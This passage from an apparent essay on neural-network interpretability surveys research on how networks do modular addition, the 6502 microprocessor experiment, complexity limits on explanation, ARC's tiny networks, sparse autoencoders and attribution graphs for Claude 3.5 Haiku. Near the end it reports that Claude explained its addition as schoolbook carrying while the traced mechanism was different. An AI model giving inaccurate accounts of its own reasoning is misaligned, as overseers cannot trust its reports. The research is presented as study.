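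The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward layer can easily compute. This would explain why a network without working attention tends to learn the Pizza.

The Pizza also has a characteristic weakness with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. The numbers 1 and 7 have the same midpoint, although 10 + 4 makes 2 and 1 + 7 makes 8. A network that used a single circle could not distinguish such pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so.

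Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they left it only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another. The standard transformer got everything right with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. Both original networks scored 100%, so, as with the two-unit network, a perfect test score did not show how the method could go wrong.

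The Clock and Pizza networks differ in their attention, so strictly speaking they are not two algorithms in one architecture. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks in between, with attention partly fixed. They found a fairly sharp boundary between Clocks and Pizzas that depended on the network's width, and some networks seemed to combine the two. So an engineer who knew the architecture well could have made a sensible guess about the algorithm, but only after somebody had trained these networks and looked inside them.

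Zhong and colleagues' most important result may be that only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. With two, three or four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add, leaving that to later work. So for most of the networks they trained, they had the complete design and all the weights but did not know the algorithm, even though the networks scored perfectly on a task simple enough for a child to do with a clock.

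### Two algorithms or one

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are really versions of the same, more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us break up a calculation with remainders into smaller ones. For example, because 12 = 3 × 4, we can add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock by using their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Divided by 3, 9 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Divided by 4, they leave 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the sum on the clock.

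On their account, networks do this approximately. Each hidden unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of the circles, which narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. The network then combines the groups from several circles, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to lead comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which counting starts again. They found about that many circles in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a road map in the same order but use different ways to keep track of the places still to visit.

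In a second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as typical examples of the Clock and the Pizza. They found that in both networks the values entering the first layer of hidden units form a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the thin ring that the Clock predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again almost indistinguishable. They go further than the first paper and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

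This has not quite settled the matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained modular addition networks with several different learning rules and applied one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures how independent the right answer's score is of the distance between the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues' Clock scored 0.85 on this test and their Pizza 0.17. The new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the Clock. The two findings need not conflict, since the test uses the network's final scores, whereas the disc appears much earlier in the network, and the networks also differ in other ways.

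A formula can fit a network fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the Clock's formula accounts for 81% of the variation in an artificial set of scores that follows the Pizza exactly, and the reverse is also true. Here, researchers can add the rival formula and see whether the fit improves, but only if they have already thought of that formula.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the same algorithm. Multiplying coordinates and taking midpoints are different procedures with different weaknesses, but at a coarser level of detail both combine partial evidence from several circles. Marr's algorithmic level does not fix how detailed a description must be, so McCracken and colleagues can be right that there is one abstract procedure while the finer distinction remains useful. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong,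 for example, requires the finer description.

But if McCracken and colleagues are right, knowing the architecture and the task may settle more than Zhong and colleagues thought. If every ordinary network that learns modular addition ends up with the same abstract procedure, an engineer who had read about it could predict the procedure of a network that nobody had opened, much as a doctor knows where a new patient's heart is. This would close part of the gap, though some details would still vary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random numbers a network starts from determine which speeds it uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that their results cover modular addition only. Llama's base-10 method for counting months is a reason for caution, because anyone who had generalised from the small networks would probably have guessed a circle of twelve.

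### A fully mapped microprocessor

Nanda and colleagues succeeded partly because their network did only one thing. Jonas and Kording (2017) had shown that even a complete map may help little with a system that does many things. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Kording and Lillicrap later argued that trained networks may have no short explanation, but this chip certainly has one.

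Engineers understand the chip completely. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Its adder is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as the chip's behavior. They then asked whether a neuroscientist's methods would produce the explanation engineers already have.

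One such method is to damage a part and see what goes wrong. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened and in 1,560 none of the games would start, but some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which one game needed and the others did not. A careless researcher might still conclude that one of them was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

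Another method is to look for parts whose activity correlates with something in the outside world. A few transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some brain cells respond to brightness. Yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording singled out directly helped set the dot's brightness. When they averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves but were only a by-product of the computation.

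Some methods did find real structure. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the decoder affects certain stored values, though it missed other influences that engineers know about. A technique that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

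The chip was already fully understood, so it was the methods that failed, and Jonas and Kording themselves say they used them naively. The result therefore doesn't show that neural networks are equally impenetrable. The experiment supports the gap reading of "deep black box", because complete knowledge of the parts did not supply the explanation, but it doesn't support the permanence reading.

The chip should have been easier to understand than ChatGPT in one respect and harder in another. A small team designed the chip in named modules with separate jobs, whereas nobody designed a language model's learned algorithm, and it may not divide up so neatly. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes this point about the brain, which may not have a hierarchy of parts like a microprocessor's. But Jonas and Kording had little choice about what the chip was doing while they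 watched it. They suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also say that if researchers had a way to guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages, because their network had only one task and they had a precise hypothesis about it. Researchers who study a language model can at least choose its inputs and repeat a narrow task as often as they like.

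The games are in programs that the chip reads from memory, not in the chip's design, so even an engineer who could account for every transistor would have to read the program to explain why a barrel rolls down a particular ladder in *Donkey Kong*. A transformer's architecture is like the chip, and its weights are like the program. People who know only the architecture are therefore worse off than Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist, who at least had recordings of the chip at work. Having the weights as well is like having the undocumented program that Belrose's critic described.

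Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists test their methods on processors, where they can check the results against what engineers know. Interpretability researchers could do the same with networks whose algorithm they have built in by hand. With a trained network, they have no known algorithm to check against. This is one reason researchers could still disagree about whether a small network that does addition used the "Clock" or the "Pizza" algorithm, even though all its weights were available for download.

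## Whether size and pre-training make a network harder to understand

ChatGPT has more parameters, more layers, and many more abilities than a small image classifier. A network can have one of these without the others, though people tend to call all three "size". A single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights. Ten layers that each connect 100 units to another 100 make a much deeper network with only 100,000 weights. Either network might do one narrow job or many.

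Søgaard's case for the degree reading concerns only the number of parameters. A model's range of abilities may matter as much, and that depends on pre-training on general text as well as size.

### Abilities that nobody specified

Whoever commissions a classifier decides beforehand what it is for. The melanoma network, for example, takes a photograph of a mole and returns a diagnosis. Its developers may not know how it reaches the diagnosis, but they know its task and can compare its answers with biopsies. Developers who pre-train a language model specify only that it should predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that such a model may still learn to translate or solve mathematical problems, and that nobody can reliably predict all its abilities before training. So the developers have to discover an ability before anyone can investigate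 how the model produces it.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that if developers first trained a model to predict tokens, then predicting tokens is all it can do. This inference leaves out later fine-tuning. It also treats the original training objective as a complete description of the resulting model, when training can produce other abilities, just as a student who studies chemistry only to pass an exam still learns some chemistry.

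Some researchers call these unplanned abilities "emergent". Others object that one can often trace an ability to the training data once it has appeared. A model's ability to suggest plausible chess moves is not very mysterious if its data included thousands of games. This is a reasonable objection to the word, but it does little to make the model less opaque, because nobody could have listed the model's abilities beforehand by reading trillions of words of text.

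It can also be hard to say which ability a model has. A model that suggests good chess moves might have memorised common openings, or it might keep track of where the pieces are. Both methods would produce the same moves in a familiar game, but only the second would still work after a strange opening. Millière and Buckner note that language models sometimes do well on a benchmark and then fail when somebody makes a trivial change to the questions. Failures can also mislead, since they may have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend carefully controlled tests with new material and research on the model's internal mechanisms.

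Even a network trained for one task may learn to compute something else. Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to find the rule he had used to label a small transformer's training data and explain how the transformer assigned its own labels. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports that its authors understood the mechanism but could not find the rule. They argued that finding it would be intractable because the transformer had not learned it. Casper could compare their answer with the rule he had written down, but no such rule exists for most of what ChatGPT does.

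Generality mainly increases the number of things to explain, and need not make each one harder to explain. Suppose a model had 1,000 separate abilities and a researcher could explain one a week. Explaining them all would take about 19 years, but each ability would be no harder to explain than it would be in a network that did nothing else. The model as a whole would be a deeper black box, but not for a user who wanted to know about one answer.

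Real abilities probably overlap. If several share the same parts, explaining one may save work on the next. Llama, for example, uses its ordinary addition mechanism to calculate with months. But a researcher who studies a shared part in only one task may misunderstand it, like the careless researcher with the *Donkey Kong* transistor.

### How much work an explanation takes

Computer scientists can compare kinds of models by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) do this for models that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. They ask, for example, how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision, and which smallest set of inputs guarantees the decision whatever the others are.

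The first question is easy to answer for a linear model. Suppose a journal's software accepts a paper if 5a + 3b + 2c is at least 4, where each letter is 1 if the paper has a certain feature and 0 if not. A paper with all three features scores 10. To find the fewest changes that would get it rejected, we remove the features with the largest weights first. Without a, the paper scores 5 and is still accepted. Without a and b, it scores 2 and is rejected, so the answer is two changes. The same method would work with a million inputs.

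In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so there may be no such order. One could try every combination, but there are about 17 trillion ways to change 10 inputs out of 100. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

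| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| Does this particular set of inputs guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

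No question in this table is easier to answer for a network than for the other models. The last question is also hard for linear models, but there is a quick way to approximate the answer well for a linear model and, on standard assumptions, none for a network. Whether trees are easier to explain than linear models depends on the question, as Creel and Zednik would expect.

These results already hold for networks with only a few layers, so they do not show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer scale of difficulty. Some hard problems become manageable if one number in them, k, stays small. For example, a method that needs 2^k × n steps takes 32 million steps when k is 5 and n is a million. Other problems seem to stay hard even when k is small, and theorists sort these into levels that correspond roughly to logic circuits with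 more and more layers.

For networks with 3t + 3 layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that the fewest-changes problem is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore at level 10 or below for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks (t = 11). So 36-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones if the levels really differ, which theorists assume but have not proved. The bounds are too loose to compare 6 layers with 12, and the proof applies only to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

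This is weaker evidence for the degree reading than it sounds, because the theorem concerns only the worst case. Adding 30 layers that pass on their inputs unchanged turns a 6-layer network into a 36-layer one without making it harder to explain. The 36-layer networks therefore include a copy of every 6-layer network, so their worst case must be at least as hard. The theorem does not establish whether the deep networks that training produces are among the hard ones.

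It also measures something other than understanding. Someone who built a network by hand to check whether a school timetable satisfies 500 conditions would know exactly how it works, but finding the fewest changes that would repair a bad timetable might still take a computer centuries. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They acknowledge that people usually define it in terms of human understanding, and that their results depend on which questions one asks.

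Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply the same mathematics to the inside of a network. In one of their definitions, a circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network when the others are removed. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 possible sets. Finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. They also prove that finding a small set of inputs that guarantees a decision is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

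These findings are compatible with those of Barceló and colleagues, since a shallow network can be hard to explain and a deep one even harder. But these findings make it less plausible that ChatGPT is opaque mainly because it has many layers.

Adolfi and colleagues also find easier questions that are still worth asking. For example, a researcher could look for a circuit that gives the right answer and identify one neuron it needs to do so. The researcher could remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed results of a popular automatic method, which also removes one component at a time.

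A problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in practice. Programs for the best-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, often work reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some circuit problems about single inputs can be translated into this problem. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but they leave the question open and say their results should not paralyse research.

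In both papers, a problem is difficult if the number of steps needed to solve it may grow exponentially with its size. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about a million when n is 20 and about a trillion when n is 40. In a tiny network, a computer can check every possible set of hidden units. A network with 16 hidden units has only 65,536 such sets, so even the hardest of these circuit problems should be solvable. One might therefore expect researchers to understand such networks completely.

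### Networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, to test that expectation. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it has studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

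The task on which ARC has spent the most time is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update their hidden values. The smallest one that ARC describes reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden units and ten weights. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. It starts with a and b at 0, and updates both values at once each time it reads a number x:

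new a = max(0, x − a + b)
new b = max(0, −x + a − b)

At the end, the score for "first" is a − b and the score for "second" is b − a. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the 3, a is 3 and b is 0. After the 5, a is max(0, 5 − 3 + 0) = 2 and b is max(0, −5 + 3 − 0) = 0. "First" scores 2 and "second" scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the final a is "second minus first" and the final b is "first minus second", with negative results replaced by 0. One of the two-unit networks for "exactly one input is 1" used the same pair of differences.

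The trained network has less tidy weights and picks the wrong number about once in 13,000 pairs. To explain this error rate, ARC worked out that the gap between the two scores is always p × first − q × second, where p and q are positive and take different values in six regions. In four of the regions, comparing p and q is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, p and q differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

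ARC counts this as an explanation because it derives the network's accuracy from its weights instead of from many tests. ARC judges such a derivation in two ways. One is to compare it with ordinary testing and see which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 by testing would take tens of thousands of examples, whereas ARC needed only a handful of calculations.

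The other, stricter test measures the coincidences the explanation relies on, in bits of surprise. If a weight was equally likely to be positive or negative, finding that it is positive counts as one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048. For the ten-weight network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing p with q in four regions, and 22 for the two close matches, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into choosing its weights. If the total is higher, the explanation treats as coincidences some facts that must have a common cause. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits here.

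Checking every region separately becomes infeasible in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Even for the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In a recurrent network, each extra number adds a step of computation but few parameters. If the 432-parameter network read twenty numbers instead of ten, it would need only 592 parameters but twice as many steps. So a network can become much harder to analyze this way while remaining tiny, and part of the difficulty of ARC's problem comes from depth rather than the number of parameters.

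The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out roughly what five of the units do. One of them keeps track of the largest number apart from the most recent one, and others leave out a different number. This could help the network find the second-largest number, which is the lowest result when each number is left out in turn. For example, if the list is 4, 9 and 7, the largest number is 9 without the 4, 7 without the 9, and 9 without the 7, so the second-largest is 7. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many more connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built one.

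Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. One found that the behavior of four units closely fits a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network then got everything right. He also found that removing almost any unit badly damages the network's accuracy, and that it seems to use slightly different methods depending on which of the two numbers comes first. ARC was encouraging but asked whether he could use his account to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, not just from watching it run.

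### Whether tiny networks can be opaque

Søgaard's bold hypothesis was that no small model is inference-opaque. *AlgZoo* isn't clearly a counterexample, because ARC's standard for understanding a network is stricter than his. Søgaard requires only that experts can explain a network's outputs. They don't need to predict how often it will be wrong, let alone do so with less computation than testing would take. The two readers who studied the 432-parameter network may eventually explain it well enough for Søgaard but not for ARC.

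ARC's *Competing with sampling* also contrasts its goal of full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for. An algorithm has to be able to use the explanation, even if no person can follow it. A network could therefore pass ARC's test and still be opaque for Søgaard.

So failing ARC's test does not refute the hypothesis. ARC has not fully explained most of the hidden units, even in plain words, and this is a bigger problem for Søgaard. He could reply that a network with 432 parameters isn't small, but then "small" would mean a few dozen parameters, and the hypothesis would cover almost no network that anyone uses.

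*AlgZoo* also shows that a network's parameter count poorly predicts how hard it is to understand. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as ARC's 432-parameter network. Yet a short trigonometric formula describes most of the larger network's hidden units, whereas ARC has a rough description of only five of its network's 16 units. ARC would probably not consider the formula a full explanation, but by a looser standard the larger network is clearly better understood. This is probably because modular addition has a neat solution that repeats across hundreds of units.

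ARC argues that fully understanding its networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because those models can easily do the same tasks. This seems right if the goal is to explain everything a language model does. But a language model's method for finding the second-largest number could still be easier to explain than the tiny network's. ARC's neat hand-built network uses 22 hidden units, while the trained one has only 16. A network with too few units may have to use each one for several purposes, which a larger network might be able to keep separate.

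Width can even make a network easier to analyse. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a later paper from ARC, shows that one can calculate the expected output of a wide network with random weights much more efficiently than by running the network on examples. But the result is for untrained networks, and a network's weights only become worth explaining through training.

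### Comparing larger and smaller models

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has conjectured that models may become harder to understand and then easier again as they improve. The researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat better ones learn confused concepts that only partly match anything people have words for. Still better models learn clearer concepts, closer to those that people use. Models far beyond human abilities might become harder to understand again, because they would use concepts that people lack.

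The conjecture is about how good a model is, not how many parameters it has. If it is correct, the degree reading could hold for a mediocre model but not for a better one, even if the better one is larger. For example, a language model's concepts for grammar might be easier to recognise than those of a small network that has learned only half the rules.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that did not, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. If people do well at this, the unit probably responds to something they can recognise. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training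 sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the latest ones seemed harder.

This counts against the hope that interpretability improves by itself as models grow, at least in vision. It is less clear that it counts against Olah's conjecture, because his supporters could say that the models of 2023 were still in the confused middle stage, or that they had clear concepts but spread each one over many units. Almost any result will fit the conjecture unless somebody says in advance how good a model has to be before its concepts become clear.

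OpenAI found a similar trend in language models the same year. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text. They scored each description by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity, with 1 for a perfect match. Of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, only a little over 1,000 got a description that scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly.

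The scores were also lower for larger models. Bills and colleagues suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain, and larger models have more of them. If so, the comparison reflects depth as well as size. The scores also depend on how well the method works. A single sentence may describe a neuron badly because the neuron does several unrelated things, even if dividing up the network differently would reveal simple parts.

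A later experiment at OpenAI changed the networks instead of the method. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed the parts of the model that each task did not need. The circuit that remained for the quotation task is easy to follow. It detects a quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and later uses attention to copy that information to the end of the quotation.

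The circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Making a model of a given size sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable, while making the sparse models larger allowed a better combination of interpretability and capability. A larger network can therefore be easier to understand than an equally capable smaller one if its developers use the extra size to keep its parts separate.

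That is hard to reconcile with the view that opacity simply increases with size. It doesn't make ChatGPT any more transparent, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, its developers did not train it this way. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-3. They explained narrow tasks that they had chosen themselves, so developers of even a sparse model would still have to find out what else it can do.

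## How much of a large model's reasoning has been traced

Gao and colleagues made their transformers easier to understand by training them in an unusual way. Researchers who study an existing commercial model have to work with the weights ordinary training produced. If the permanence reading of "deep black box" is right, they will never fully understand such a model. So far they have traced parts of how a few models reach some of their answers, and they disagree about how much further their methods can go.

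### From neurons to features

Most neurons in a language model (the hidden units in its feed-forward layers) respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a difficult starting point for tracing its reasoning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses a combination of neurons for each concept instead of a single one.

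Four neurons, for example, can represent six concepts, because they form six different pairs and each concept can have its own. "Bee" might be neurons 1 and 2, "tax" neurons 1 and 3, and "Paris" neurons 1 and 4. A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would see it activate for bees, taxes and Paris, and could not say what it was for. The pairs still identify the concepts if few occur at once. If all four neurons are active, the text might be about bees and the concept that uses neurons 3 and 4, or about taxes and the concept that uses neurons 2 and 4.

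Researchers try to undo the mixing with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the model's activations into values for a much larger set of units, then has to rebuild the original activations from those values. Its loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for active units)

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to account for the activations with as few active units as possible, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the four-neuron example, an autoencoder with six units could assign one unit to each pair of neurons. Researchers call these units features and label them by reading the passages that activate them.

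In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers found features for hedging or hesitating and for musical genres that express discontent. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found about 3% at best.

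A sensible label doesn't prove that a feature is part of the model's algorithm. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders often score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, both for how easy their features are to describe and for how accurately they rebuild the activations. A random transformer has learned nothing, so these scores cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against. Researchers therefore have to change a feature and see whether the model's answer changes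 as they predicted.

### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but not how the model computes the next ones from them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a related network called a transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The transcoder's features can then replace the layer's neurons. In their version, each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one.

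Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer model with features. They tested the replacement model on passages where the original had predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence, and the two models agreed on the most likely token only half the time.

To study a particular answer, they first add correction terms, which make the replacement's activations and output match the original exactly. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, so that each token always takes information from the same earlier tokens. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes

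its activation × the weight of the connection.

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. An attribution graph shows features as points and these contributions as lines between them.

Even a short prompt can produce a diagram with millions of lines. A program removes the least important parts, and the pruned diagram typically has a tenth of the points and accounts for about 20% less of the model's behavior. It may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

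The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" more likely. It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which might be a memorised shortcut.

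Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features found using a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a correlation, such as the one Jonas and Kording found between certain transistors and the brightness of the screen.

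### How Claude added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the same method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they did not have to guess its role from a few examples. For 36 + 59, the model works roughly as follows:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
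2. On one path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
3. On a parallel path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for adding such numbers, which in turn activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
4. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Another path has intermediate precision. The method works because only one number has the right last digit and is less than 5 away from the rough total, provided the rough total is itself that close to the right answer. It doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough total already includes whatever the last digits add to the tens.

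Ameisen and colleagues call the features that combine two digits "lookup table" features, because they work like a memorised addition table. The architecture makes an intermediate step like this necessary, because a feature adds up the evidence from its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature responded directly to any pair that makes 5, so that both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 activated it. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 regroup the same four pieces of evidence, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold, although they make 4 and 6.

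The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for rough size, the path for the last digit kept working. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91, so their account predicts which part of the answer will be wrong better than it predicts the wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out this mismatch and warn against reading too much into the 98.

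The same lookup feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped produce the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

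This test is impressive because a feature from sums such as 36 + 59 predicted the effect of an intervention on a very different sort of text. The explanation is still incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues do not know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it recognises which numbers to add.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before instead. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through separate adjustments that training made to its weights. Nothing in this process ensures that Claude's explanation describes the method it used.

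### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They mostly publish the successes, and warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case, they asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. But they found such features in only about half the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

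Some of the gaps result from how researchers construct the graphs. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the graph for a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

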